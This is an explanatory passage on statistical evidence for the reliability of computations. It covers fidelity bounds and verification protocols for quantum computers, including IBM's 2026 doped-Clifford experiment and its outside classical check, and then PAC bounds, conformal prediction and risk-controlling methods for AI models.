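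### Measuring fidelity directly

Users can also test how closely the machine's state matches the intended one. Reconstructing the whole state is impractical for more than a few qubits, but Flammia and Liu (2011), in *Direct Fidelity Estimation from Few Pauli Measurements*, showed how to estimate the match without doing so.

Their method measures each qubit in one of three standard ways or leaves it out. Each measurement gives +1 or −1, and the tester multiplies the results together. With n qubits there are 4ⁿ combinations of measurements. Write χ(k) for the average result of combination k, divided by the square root of 2ⁿ. The fidelity is then

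F = Σ χ_ideal(k) · χ_actual(k)

where the sum runs over all the combinations. Instead of measuring them all, the tester picks combinations at random, choosing k with probability χ_ideal(k)², and averages the ratio χ_actual(k)/χ_ideal(k). This is importance sampling again. It concentrates on the measurements most likely to reveal a departure from the intended state.

If the tester draws 1/(ε²δ) combinations and repeats each one enough times, the true fidelity lies within 2ε of the estimate with probability at least 1 − 2δ. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 64,000 combinations, regardless of the number of qubits.

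The number of repetitions, or shots, is harder to control. For the states that Clifford gates produce, it doesn't grow with the size of the machine, and by Hoeffding's inequality about 2,950 shots in total are enough for the same margin and confidence. For an arbitrary 50-qubit state, Flammia and Liu's formula allows for more than 10¹⁹ shots, which would take about 500,000 years at a million per second. *Nonstabilizerness determining the hardness of direct fidelity estimation* (2022) links the difficulty to how far a state is from those that Clifford gates can make, so the method needs the fewest shots for computations that don't require a quantum computer.

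Flammia and Liu's method can still save a lot of time on small systems. In one experiment, measuring an eight-qubit state took ten hours and processing the data took a week. Flammia and Liu calculated that their method would need 80 minutes of measurement and a few seconds of processing, if one common kind of noise dominated.

Fidelity limits how far an algorithm's success rate can fall below its ideal value. The probability of any measured result differs from its ideal value by at most √(1 − F), where F is the fidelity. At a fidelity of 0.99, an algorithm that should succeed two thirds of the time will succeed at least about 57% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 2,330 runs to reduce the chance of a wrong answer to one in a billion. If the fidelity may be below about 0.972, the success rate could be under one half, and a majority vote can no longer be relied on to give the right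 answer.

Even at 0.99, the user can't claim an overall error rate of one in a billion. The vote is that reliable only if the fidelity estimate is right, the machine stays the same between the test and the computation, and the measurements are accurate. The estimate may have only 95% confidence. The supplement to *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) says that the estimate is correct on average only if there is no experimental or calibration bias.

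### Cross-entropy scores

For the largest experiments, physicists have often used a cheaper substitute for fidelity. In random circuit sampling, they run a randomly chosen circuit many times and collect the strings of 0s and 1s that it produces. An ideal machine returns some strings more often than others. A common form of the cross-entropy score is

score = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

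Random guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect machine running random circuits scores about 1, because it returns likelier strings more often and its strings are on average twice as likely as a typical one.

The score can estimate fidelity because a machine that works perfectly in a fraction F of its runs and produces random strings in the rest would score 2F + (1 − F) − 1, which equals F. Real noise behaves roughly like this if errors are weak and independent and the circuit scrambles them thoroughly.

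Without those assumptions, the score can differ greatly from the true fidelity. A device that always returned the same string, chosen to have twice the average ideal probability, would score 1 even though its state had almost no fidelity. That failure would be obvious from the output, but subtler correlated errors might go unnoticed.

Calculating the score also requires the ideal probabilities, which an ordinary computer has to work out by simulating the circuit. In the most interesting experiments, that simulation is infeasible, so researchers have to calculate scores for smaller or simpler circuits and extrapolate. IBM (2026) says that proving the answers correct for circuits that can't feasibly be simulated is itself infeasible without strong assumptions about the machine's inner workings.

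### Cancelling errors or discarding them

Error mitigation adjusts the average of many noisy runs without repairing the individual runs. One method, zero-noise extrapolation, deliberately increases the noise and uses the results to estimate what the average would be with no noise. Suppose the measured average is 0.80 at the normal noise level and 0.64 at twice that level. A straight line through these points gives 0.96 at zero noise, while an exponential curve gives 1.00, and two points aren't enough to determine which is right.

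Probabilistic error cancellation has a firmer basis. Engineers first measure the noise, then run randomly altered versions of the circuit and combine the results with positive and negative weights, so that the noise cancels on average. If their noise model is accurate, they can prove an error bar for the answer. But the weights amplify random variation, so the method needs many more runs. Lanes and colleagues give the cost as roughly

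(1 + 15ε/8)^(nd)

for n qubits and d layers of gates, where ε is the error rate of a two-qubit gate. With 100 qubits, 50 layers and an error rate of 0.1%, the factor is about 12,000. With 100 layers it is about 140 million.

An accurate average can answer questions such as how magnetised a material is, but it doesn't help someone who needs a single correct output, such as the factors of a number. Quantum Advantage Pathways' *Provable Confidence Bounds* explains that engineers can instead add checks that detect errors, then discard the runs that fail. This too requires many runs in large circuits. If each of 1,000 gates has a 0.5% chance of causing a detectable error, only 0.7% of the runs pass.

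Discarding suspicious runs works best alongside error correction, when there are few of them. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports another experiment on Helios, in which discarding 0.4% of runs reduced the estimated logical error rate from about 46 to 9 per million rounds. The uncertainty range for the lower figure is about 2 to 52 per million, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

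### Checking a machine that nobody trusts

An interactive proof can check a quantum computation without a model of the noise. The user asks the quantum computer questions chosen to expose a false answer, even if the owner has programmed the machine to cheat. The protocol must be complete, meaning that the user will accept a true answer with high probability if the machine works and follows the protocol. It must also be sound, meaning that the user has only a small chance of accepting a false answer from any machine.

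Early protocols required the user to own a small quantum computer or to query two entangled machines that couldn't communicate with each other. Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018) gave the first protocol that lets a user check a single quantum machine with an ordinary computer.

The user first turns the yes-or-no question into one about energy: a low-energy quantum state exists if the answer is yes, and every state has high energy if it is no. A state's energy can be estimated by measuring each qubit in one of two ways, known as standard and Hadamard. A user with a trusted measuring device could therefore ask for the state and check its energy. Mahadev's protocol forces the untrusted machine to act as that device.

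For each qubit that needs a Hadamard measurement, the user sends the machine a function in which every output comes from exactly two inputs, and keeps a secret key. The machine links its qubit to a superposition of inputs (a quantum combination of many values at once), measures the function's output and sends it back, which commits the machine to a state. The machine now holds a superposition of the two inputs that produce that output. It can't work out both inputs, but the user can with the key.

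The user then gives the machine one of two challenges, chosen at random. In the first, the machine must return an input that matches the output, which tests whether it followed the instructions. In the second, it must return the results of Hadamard measurements, which can be decoded only with the key. For qubits that need a standard measurement, the user sends a function with one input per output and reads the result from the commitment. The machine can't distinguish the two types of function, so it can't tailor its replies to the measurement the user wants.

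A single run is weak evidence. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) shows that a cheating machine passes a run with probability at most 3/4, so its chance of passing all of 73 separate runs is below one in a billion. Noise may lead the user to reject true answers, but it doesn't make false answers easier to accept. For example, an honest machine that passes each run 99% of the time would pass all 73 only 48% of the time. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) showed how to make both rejecting true answers and accepting false ones negligibly rare.

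Soundness, like a confidence level, doesn't give the probability that an accepted answer is false. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will cooperate. Under the guarantee described in *Composable Verification in the Circuit-Model via Magic-Blindness* (2026), a server running a verified quantum computation for a user can force the user to abandon it but can't corrupt an accepted result.

Mahadev's protocol replaces assumptions about noise with a mathematical one. It is sound only if quantum computers can't efficiently solve "learning with errors", the problem of recovering secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Nobody has proved this, so users have to judge how likely it is to be true. According to *Noise-Robustness for Delegated Quantum Computation in the Circuit Model* (2025), it was still an open problem whether an ordinary computer can check any quantum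 computation without such an assumption. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2026) achieves this for a specially constructed problem that involves an oracle, a hypothetical black box that answers certain questions instantly. This result doesn't settle the question for real computations.

The other obstacle is the extra work for the quantum computer, which has to evaluate cryptographic functions in superposition as well as do the computation itself. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* (Holler and Natarajan, 2026) reduces the total work so that it grows only slightly faster than the number of gates in the original circuit. The protocol also relies on learning with errors, and a machine that could run it on a useful problem would almost certainly need error correction.

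### What each method establishes

| Method | Claim it supports | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the answer | This answer is correct | The check is valid | Low, but few problems allow it |
| Fault tolerance | Logical errors are rarer than a stated rate | Physical errors are below the threshold and mostly independent | Tens to thousands of physical qubits per logical qubit |
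| Direct fidelity estimation | Fidelity is within a stated margin, at a stated confidence level | Measurements are accurate and the machine is stable | Constant for Clifford circuits, exponential at worst |
| Cross-entropy score | Fidelity is probably near this value | Errors are independent and scramble the output | Exponential classical simulation, or extrapolation |
| Error mitigation with proven error bars | An average is within a stated margin | The noise model is accurate | Runs grow exponentially with circuit size |
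| Error detection | The remaining runs contain fewer errors | The checks catch most errors | Discarded runs grow exponentially with circuit size |
| Interactive proof | A yes-or-no answer is correct, except with a small probability | Learning with errors is hard for quantum computers | A much larger quantum computation |

### How much proof to demand

Lanes and colleagues want researchers to claim a quantum advantage only if the output can be rigorously validated and the quantum machine is demonstrably more efficient, cheaper or more accurate than classical computing alone. As validation, they accept proven error bars, answers that an ordinary computer can check, and answers that users can rank. By this standard, they consider several claims based on random circuit sampling "unsubstantiated", including ones from Google and Quantinuum.

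IBM and Pasqal compete with those companies, so they have an interest in what counts as quantum advantage. But the technical objection doesn't depend on who makes it, and Preskill agrees that nobody can efficiently check random circuit sampling in the hardest cases. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which Preskill co-wrote, lists verifiability as one of five properties of an ideal quantum advantage, along with predictability, typicality, robustness and usefulness. Because these properties describe an ideal, a result that can't be verified could still count as a quantum advantage.

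Some of those results may be scientifically valuable. Quantum computers have used more than 4,000 two-qubit gates to simulate electrons on a six-by-six grid, which is too large for an exact classical calculation. The results differed from those of approximate classical methods, and researchers at the company Phasecraft argue that the quantum results are more trustworthy. They rely on heuristic evidence, meaning checks that make an answer more believable without proving a bound on its error. Such checks include solving small cases with known answers and confirming that the number of particles, or another quantity that should stay constant, does not change.

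Lanes and colleagues also give heuristic checks considerable weight. A proven error bar depends on a noise model and on knowledge of the hardware, and both need testing. Heuristic checks can test them and lay the groundwork for a later proof. But Lanes and colleagues warn that easy cases may not show the difficulties of hard ones. If a machine gets 50 small problems right, the rule of three puts its failure rate on problems like those below 6% at 95% confidence. That bound applies to larger problems only if someone can show that the machine fails in the same way on them as on the small ones.

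## Quantum experiments that reported error bounds

In July 2026, researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago ran a quantum computation that they could not check on an ordinary computer. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* reported that the resulting state had a fidelity of at least 0.284, at 95% confidence. A revised experiment that September raised the lower bound to 0.349. The computation, a form of random circuit sampling, has no practical use. The experiment is relevant here because it attached a stated confidence level to a computation whose answers nobody had checked.

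The researchers started with a circuit that is easy to check. They then changed it into one that is hard to check, and under their assumptions this change could lower the fidelity only slightly.

### From an easy circuit to a hard one

The easy circuit contains only Clifford gates, so direct fidelity estimation needs few measurements. Physicists can list the stabilizers of the state the circuit should produce. Stabilizers are combinations of measurements whose results always multiply to a known value for that state. Noise makes some of these products wrong. The fidelity equals the share of right products minus the share of wrong ones, averaged over all the stabilizers. In the revised experiment, the team measured 80 randomly chosen stabilizers and got a fidelity of 0.38, which means that about 69% of the products were right and 31% were wrong. Random results would be right half the time,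 giving a fidelity of about zero.

Even the fidelity of 0.38 depended on detecting errors. Sixty-four qubits carried out the computation and 12 more served as checks. Each check qubit interacts with a neighbour at several moments during the circuit, which the team chose so that the effects cancel if no error occurs. An error between those moments can stop the effects from cancelling and flip the check qubit's final measurement. Physicists call this a spacetime code, because each check compares the circuit at different times as well as in different places. The team discarded every run in which a check detected an error. Without the checks, the fidelity was 0.0029, about 130 times lower.

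IBM describes this as error correction on "logical qubits", but the code only detects errors, and each logical qubit is a single physical qubit.

Ordinary computers can simulate Clifford circuits efficiently, so the next step was to add T gates. A T gate rotates a qubit by an eighth of a turn around one axis, while Clifford gates allow only quarter turns. Simulation methods designed for Clifford circuits slow down rapidly as the number of T gates grows.

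T gates in the wrong places would set off the checks, so the team inserted them only in the checks' blind spots, where a particular kind of error would go unnoticed. A T gate is a rotation of the same kind as that error, so the checks don't detect it and still respond to real errors exactly as before. The revised circuit has 314 T gates. On IBM's machines they should also add almost no noise, because the control software makes them by shifting the phase of later pulses instead of sending a new one. Consistent with this, the share of runs that passed the checks was 0.038% without T gates and 0.040% with them.

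The last step limits how much fidelity the T gates can cost. Some of the errors that escape the checks ruin the easy circuit's state, and others happen to leave it unchanged. A ruined run already counts as zero in the easy circuit's fidelity, so T gates can't make it any worse. They can turn a harmless error into a damaging one. The loss is therefore no larger than the share of accepted runs that contain a harmless error:

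F(hard) ≥ F(easy) − P(harmless error | run accepted)

The team estimated that share by simulating errors in the easy circuit on an ordinary computer, using noise of various strengths and types. It came to about 1% at most.

### The arithmetic behind 0.349

Both numbers on the right of the formula are estimates. The fidelity of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.01, and the loss of 0.010 has one of about 0.001. The team took a low value for the first and a high value for the second, each 1.96 standard errors from the estimate:

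0.38 − 1.96 × 0.01 ≈ 0.360

0.010 + 1.96 × 0.001 ≈ 0.012

0.360 − 0.012 = 0.348

The published 0.349 comes from unrounded figures. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so by the union bound both hold with at least 95% confidence. The same sum gives the July figure to within rounding.

| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits in the computation | 70, in a line | 64, in a ring |
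| Check qubits | 27 | 12 |
| Layers of two-qubit gates | 70 | 73 |
| T gates | 468 | 314 |
| Fidelity of the easy circuit | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Largest estimated loss | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Lower bound for the hard circuit, at 95% confidence | 0.284 | 0.349 |
| Share of runs kept | 0.059% | 0.040% |

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, and 80 stabilizers are a small sample of the 2⁶⁴ possible ones. Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so a cautious regulator might prefer the lower limit it gives for the easy circuit, which is only 0.11.

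A different test plan could have brought the lower limit much closer to the measured average. About 7,700 runs of the easy circuit passed the checks, roughly 96 for each stabilizer. If each of those runs had measured its own randomly chosen stabilizer and the average had still been 0.38, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a lower limit of about 0.35.

### The price of throwing runs away

The machine ran the hard circuit 3.5 million times and kept about 1 run in 2,500. Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026) reports that this produced 1,389 samples in about 15 minutes of a roughly five-hour campaign. The team spent most of the remaining time measuring versions of the circuit that it could check.

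This is practical for a circuit of this size but quickly becomes impractical for larger ones. With twice as many gates and checks and the same error rates, the machine would keep about 1 run in 6 million. It would produce one accepted sample roughly every half hour, compared with more than one a second now, and those samples would have a fidelity of about 0.14.

### What the bound takes for granted

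The formula holds only if the easy and hard circuits are subject to the same noise. To make this likely, the team ran the two kinds of circuit mixed in random order, so that any drift in the machine would affect both. The share of accepted runs fell during the session, which shows that some drift occurred.

The proof also requires errors to behave like random flips of individual qubits or groups of qubits. Coherent noise doesn't, so the team inserted random extra gates that leave the ideal computation unchanged but turn coherent errors into random flips on average. The noise can otherwise be strong, uneven and correlated in space and time. Cross-entropy scores need much stronger assumptions.

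The bound is weakest against errors that the checks can't detect. If the T gates caused such errors, the hard circuit would lose fidelity while the share of accepted runs stayed the same, so matching acceptance rates can't rule this out. The bound would also fail if the noise consisted mainly of errors that are harmless to the easy circuit. The researchers consider both cases physically unrealistic and argue that their other tests would have exposed them.

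Those tests used versions of the circuit of intermediate difficulty. When quarter-turn or half-turn gates replaced the 314 T gates, the circuit could still be checked, and its fidelity was again 0.38. With five T gates, direct fidelity estimation still worked and gave 0.42, with a standard error of 0.02. With 75 T gates, the team had to use a cross-entropy score, which came to 0.38. Calculating the ideal probability of each sample took an average of 15 hours on a powerful server. The team had no such check for the circuit with all 314 T gates, so the case for it still involves some extrapolation, although from circuits much closer to it than in earlier experiments.

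### An outside check

In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) tested the July circuit more strictly than its makers had planned. In *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, they calculated the exact ideal probability of each of the 2,051 published samples, which took 37.3 minutes on 256 graphics processors (GPUs).

A direct simulation would follow 2⁷⁰ amplitudes from the first layer of gates to the last. Manabe and colleagues instead worked along the line of qubits, from one end to the other. Neighbouring qubits interact in every second layer, so only 35 gates link each qubit to the next, and each link has two possible values. The calculation therefore holds 2³⁵ numbers at a time, which fit in the memory of eight GPUs. The 468 T gates, added to defeat other kinds of simulation, did not make this one harder, because each acts on a single qubit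 and merges into a neighbouring step.

Manabe and colleagues used the exact probabilities to calculate a cross-entropy estimate of the fidelity, which was 0.350 with a 95% interval from 0.298 to 0.403. The whole interval lies above the claimed minimum of 0.284.

Manabe and colleagues also estimated how long the same GPUs would need to match the quantum computer at its own task. The classical output can be imperfect too, so matching a fidelity of 0.284 requires exact calculation for only 583 of the 2,051 samples, and the rest can be random strings. The projected time was 10.6 minutes, compared with the 16.1 minutes the quantum computer had taken.

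In IBM's July announcement, Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said that the computation was "beyond the practical reach of classical computers" and that it came with a statistical lower bound on how faithfully the machine had carried it out. The claim about classical computers was refuted within weeks. The lower bound passed a test in which a fidelity estimate of 0.1 would have been strong evidence against it.

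Measurements can support a fidelity bound because it concerns one machine running one circuit. A claim that classical computers can't do something is harder to support because it covers every method that anyone might invent. Failed attempts are only weak evidence for it, and one success refutes it. In this case, the calculation that refuted the claim about classical computers is also the best outside evidence for the fidelity bound.

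The cross-entropy estimate still does not prove the bound, because it relies on the usual assumptions about scrambling and noise and treats the samples as independent. Cross-entropy scores also tend to overstate fidelity when the final measurements are faulty. But these assumptions differ from the ones behind the bound, so a single mistake is less likely to have produced both results.

The simulation led the researchers to redesign the experiment as a ring. Joining the two ends of the line removes the place where the sweep began. Computing a single output probability of the revised circuit by the same method would take about 10²⁶ operations, more than 200 billion times as many as for the first circuit. Manabe and colleagues considered that impractical.

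Others have since tried a different method. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (November 2026) presents a classical sampler for the revised circuit. The sampler replaces each T gate with an extra qubit and recalculates some results at higher precision to certify its own fidelity. Exame describes the contest between quantum and classical methods as still open. The outcome matters little to anyone who only wants to rely on the output, because a faster classical simulation doesn't make the quantum computer's samples worse.

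### Trust without a proven bound

The experiment was one of three that IBM presented as "trusted quantum computation" on the same day. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes the other two, in which the quantum computers estimated physical quantities and the researchers relied mainly on agreement between different methods and machines.

The company Qedma, with the Japanese institute RIKEN and the company BlueQubit, simulated how a magnetic system responds to repeated pulses of energy, using up to 74 qubits. The quantum computer showed long-lasting oscillations that two leading classical methods did not, and in the hardest cases the classical methods disagreed with each other. To support the quantum result, Qedma points out that two kinds of error mitigation gave the same answer and that a partial repeat on a Quantinuum machine was consistent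 with it.

The company Algorithmiq used 56 qubits to study how information spreads through an irregular material. Methods from at least three classical simulation groups gave conflicting predictions, so there was no reliable answer to compare the results with. IBM (2026) says that the results remained stable when the researchers deliberately changed the noise by adding more of it, altering the gates' calibration and switching between processors.

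Changing the noise is a better test than repeating the same run, because an answer produced by noise would probably change too. But Algorithmiq applied the same error-mitigation method each time, and a flaw in that method could shift every result in the same direction. Qedma guarded against this better by comparing two methods, but agreement between runs or between methods does not put a bound on the error.

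Both groups also used or demonstrated error mitigation with proven error bars. Commenting on the Algorithmiq result, Gambetta looked forward to "progress towards rigorous error bars", which suggests that IBM does not consider the problem solved.

### Learning what the machine does

In an analog quantum simulator, physicists arrange atoms or ions to interact roughly as the particles in some material do, then let them evolve, without running a circuit, and measure the result. In *Bounded-Error Quantum Simulation via Hamiltonian and Lindbladian Learning*, Kraft, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed a method for bounding the error in such a simulator's predictions and tried it on chains of 10 and 51 calcium ions.

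They treated the machine as a black box. They prepared the ions in simple states, let them evolve for up to about a millisecond and measured small groups of them. They then fitted a model of the form

H = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c_M h_M

H, the Hamiltonian, determines how the ions evolve. Each h is a possible influence, such as an interaction between a particular pair of ions, and the matching c is its strength. The fit also covered how the surroundings disturb the ions. In the ten-ion chain, the main disturbance was noise from the laser that illuminated all the ions at once.

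Since the measurements are limited, the fit gives a range for each strength. Kraft and colleagues drew 50 sets of strengths from these ranges, simulated the ions' behaviour under each set and took the spread of the results as a 95% prediction interval. The interval shows how uncertainty about the machine affects the quantity a physicist wants to know. Most of the later measurements on the ten ions agreed with the intervals. Kraft and colleagues think the exceptions came from drifting controls or collisions with stray gas molecules.

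The method can also show that a model is wrong. If the model is right, the mismatch between model and data comes only from the limited number of runs, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of runs. Four times as many runs should halve it. If the model leaves something out, the mismatch eventually stops shrinking, because more data can't make up for the missing term. With ten ions, the mismatch started to level off in this way for models in which only nearby ions interacted. A model in which every ion could affect every other did better, and adding the disturbances improved it further.

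Even the best model fell somewhat short of the ideal 1/√N line. Kraft and colleagues attributed this to measurement errors and the coarse spacing of their measurement times, and reproduced the pattern in a simulation that misread 2% of outcomes. Most methods in this subject assume that the model is right, so a warning sign in the data is valuable, although it can reveal only mistakes larger than the remaining statistical noise.

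The 51-ion model had 14,229 adjustable numbers, fitted to 440,000 runs. Kraft and colleagues tested its predictions against a separate run on another day, and most of the measurements were compatible with them. They ignored disturbances from the surroundings when calculating the intervals for these predictions, although they had found some that their simplification did not cover. They suggest this as one reason why the other measurements did not match.

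Both sets of intervals required an ordinary computer to simulate the ions, which defeats the purpose of a quantum simulator. Kraft and colleagues therefore also used bounds that need no simulation. One of them says that, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−c²/2), a measured average differs from its expected value by no more than

2tδc√M

where t is the time, δ is the uncertainty in each strength, M is the number of strengths and the measurement has outcomes between −1 and 1. Here c sets the confidence level, and 95% requires a c of about 2.7. For ten ions there are about 100 strengths, each uncertain by about 13 radians per second. The margin is then about 0.07 after a tenth of a millisecond and about 0.7 after a full millisecond, by which time it says very little about a quantity that can only lie between −1 and 1. Keeping the margin the same for twice as long takes four times as many runs.

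The bounds cover only statistical uncertainty within the chosen model, so they leave out drift, systematic measurement errors and noise with a long memory unless someone extends the model to include them. They also apply to the machine as built, which can differ from the one its designers intended. In the ten-ion chain, neighbouring ions interacted more strongly than theory predicted, and the interaction fell off with distance faster than the expected power law. A physicist studying a material that follows the power law would therefore get an accurate prediction for a slightly different material.

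### How close this comes to a reliability statement

The fidelity bound is one of the few claims about quantum computers that include every part of a reliability statement: a property (closeness to the intended state), conditions (one circuit on one machine during one session), a figure, a confidence level and a list of assumptions.

A fidelity of 0.349 is too low to rely on. It doesn't mean that 34.9% of the answers are right, and the 95% confidence applies to the bound, not to the answers. By the √(1 − F) rule for measured results, the probability of any outcome could differ from its ideal value by up to 0.81. An answer that should appear 80% of the time might never appear, so repeating the computation and taking a majority vote wouldn't help. For the same circuit to reach a fidelity of 0.99, the errors that escape the checks would have to be about 100 times rarer.

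A low fidelity is still far better than zero fidelity for sampling, but nobody can tell which of the 1,389 samples came from runs without errors.

Each bound also applies to only one circuit, while a customer usually wants to know how often a machine fails across many different jobs. The customer would need a new certificate for each job, and many jobs could not have one. The IBM and Chicago researchers could put their T gates where the checks would not detect them, but in a chemistry calculation the algorithm determines where the T gates go.

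## Statistical guarantees for AI models

The fidelity bounds in the last section each applied to one circuit. Statistical guarantees for AI models usually apply to a whole stream of inputs, such as next month's customer questions, and limit how often the model will fail across them. Many descend from an idea that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984, now known as "probably approximately correct" learning. A learning procedure meets this standard if, given enough examples, it produces a model for which

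P(error ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The error is the model's failure rate on new inputs from the same source as the examples. "Approximately" refers to ε, the permitted failure rate. "Probably" refers to δ, the chance that the examples were so unrepresentative that the procedure produced a model with a failure rate above ε. The reliability is 1 − ε and the confidence level is 1 − δ. For example, a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 at 95% confidence means ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

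### Bounds from test data and from training data

The simplest way to get such a bound is to test the finished model on held-out examples, which the developers kept out of training. Hoeffding's inequality, which earlier limited the error of majority votes on a quantum computer, gives

true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of held-out examples. If a model gets 200 of 10,000 wrong, the observed error is 2%, the margin at 95% confidence is 1.2 percentage points, and the true error is at most 3.2%.

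The exact binomial bound for the same result is about 2.2%, and the difference between it and Hoeffding's bound grows when failures are rare. After 2,995 tests without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality limits the failure rate to 2.2%, while the zero-failure rule limits it to 0.1%. But Hoeffding's inequality works for any score between 0 and 1, including partial marks, which the binomial formula can't handle.

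Developers would save a lot of data if they could calculate a bound from the training examples alone. The difficulty is that training picks the model *because* it does well on those examples. A valid bound has to allow for every model that training could have picked, and by the union bound the margin becomes

√((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where M is the number of possible models. A small network with a million adjustable numbers, stored in 16 bits each, has 2^16,000,000 possible versions. With 60,000 training examples, the margin is about 960 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

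More sophisticated mathematics offers limited help. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, but their error on new images was no better than guessing. Any bound on error that depends only on a network's size and training error must hold for these networks too, so it can't be much use for networks trained on correct labels.

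Better bounds use more information about the trained network. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained a bound of 16% on the error of a network that sorts handwritten digits into two groups. The network's error on held-out images was about 3%, and Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 such images would have given a bound below 5%. A held-out test is therefore usually better for a model that already exists.

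### Conformal prediction

A company may also want to know which answers it can trust. The model's own probabilities are a poor guide. Rajendran, Simeone and Al-Hashimi (2023), in *Towards Efficient and Trustworthy AI Through Hardware-Algorithm-Communication Co-Design*, note that AI models tend to be overconfident, and that larger models tend to be worse calibrated even when they are more accurate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gets a guarantee out of these probabilities without assuming that they are right. Instead of one answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The procedure is short:

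1. Take n held-out cases with known answers, called the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the billing chatbot has to sort messages into refunds, late fees and fraud, and the company wants the set of categories it returns to include the right one 80% of the time. The nine calibration messages have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.60, and the chatbot returns every category with a probability of at least 40%.

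A message with probabilities of 55% for a refund, 42% for a late fee and 3% for fraud gets a set containing refund and late fee. A message with 97% for a refund gets a set containing only refund. If the probabilities are 35%, 33% and 32%, the set is empty, and the company could hand the message to a person.

If the nine old messages and the new one are exchangeable, the new message's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the right category. This 80% guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model's sets are larger and less useful. The argument fails if the later messages differ in kind from the calibration messages, as the next section explains.

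### Three meanings of 80% coverage

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer. The 80% in the example is an average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, each with nine new calibration messages. The company has only one calibration set, and nine messages may give a misleading threshold. Its actual coverage has a 44% chance of being below 80% and a 7% chance of being below 60%.

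More calibration cases narrow the range of likely coverage. The company can also set a more cautious threshold, so that it can claim a minimum coverage at a stated confidence level. With 1,000 calibration cases, it would use the 901st lowest score as the threshold for an average coverage of 90%. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 90% with this particular calibration set, it would use the 916th.

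The gap between the two claims matters more when the required reliability is very high. Average coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999 calibration cases, with the highest score as the threshold. But with 999 cases, there is a 37% chance that the threshold misses more than 1 case in 1,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 cases, the same number the zero-failure rule requires, because the calculation is the same.

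Neither claim guarantees coverage for any particular group of users. If nine messages in ten are in English and have 95% coverage, and the rest are in Spanish and have 45%, the overall coverage is 90%. The company can calibrate each language separately, but then every group needs its own calibration cases. An average coverage of 99.9% in each of 50 groups would require about 50,000 cases in total.

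Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average across inputs, but not for each individual input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that, when inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee coverage for every input without further assumptions. A customer therefore can't get a figure for the reliability of the answer to their own question from conformal prediction alone.

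### Controlling other kinds of failure

Some users need to limit errors other than leaving out the right answer. For example, a company that uses an AI tool to mark suspicious charges on bills may want it to miss no more than 5% of the wrong charges on average. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to such cases.

The tool needs a setting, λ, such that raising it makes the tool mark more charges. For each λ, the company uses held-out bills to calculate an upper bound, at confidence level 1 − δ, on the average share of wrong charges that the tool misses. It then picks the lowest λ for which this bound, and the bound for every higher λ, is below 5%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is then also below 5%. With 1,000 bills and Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the average share missed on the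 held-out bills must be below about 1.1%.

The company doesn't have to correct for comparing many settings, because raising λ can only reduce the misses. The chosen setting's true average can exceed 5% only if the bound fails at the one value of λ where it crosses 5%.

Other settings have less predictable effects. If a chatbot declines every question on which its confidence falls below a threshold, raising the threshold may remove a larger share of the good answers than of the bad ones, which increases the error rate among the remaining answers. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles this by testing each setting. The company starts from the hypothesis that the setting breaks the limit, and accepts the setting only if the held-out data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis.

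With 100 settings, the company could divide its permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. Each setting would then need about 7,600 clean answers to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The company needs fewer answers if it tests the settings in an order fixed in advance, usually from the most cautious to the least, and stops at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full 5% and needs only 2,995 clean answers. At a setting where the chatbot answers only 60% of questions, the company has to collect about 5,000 questions to get that many answers.

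### Fewer answers, fewer errors

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) applies this kind of sequential testing to language models that judge other models' answers. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, but the judges often disagree with people. In the paper's method, the judge estimates its confidence by simulating how several different people would vote. If its confidence is below a threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger model, which can also decline to answer if it isn't confident enough.

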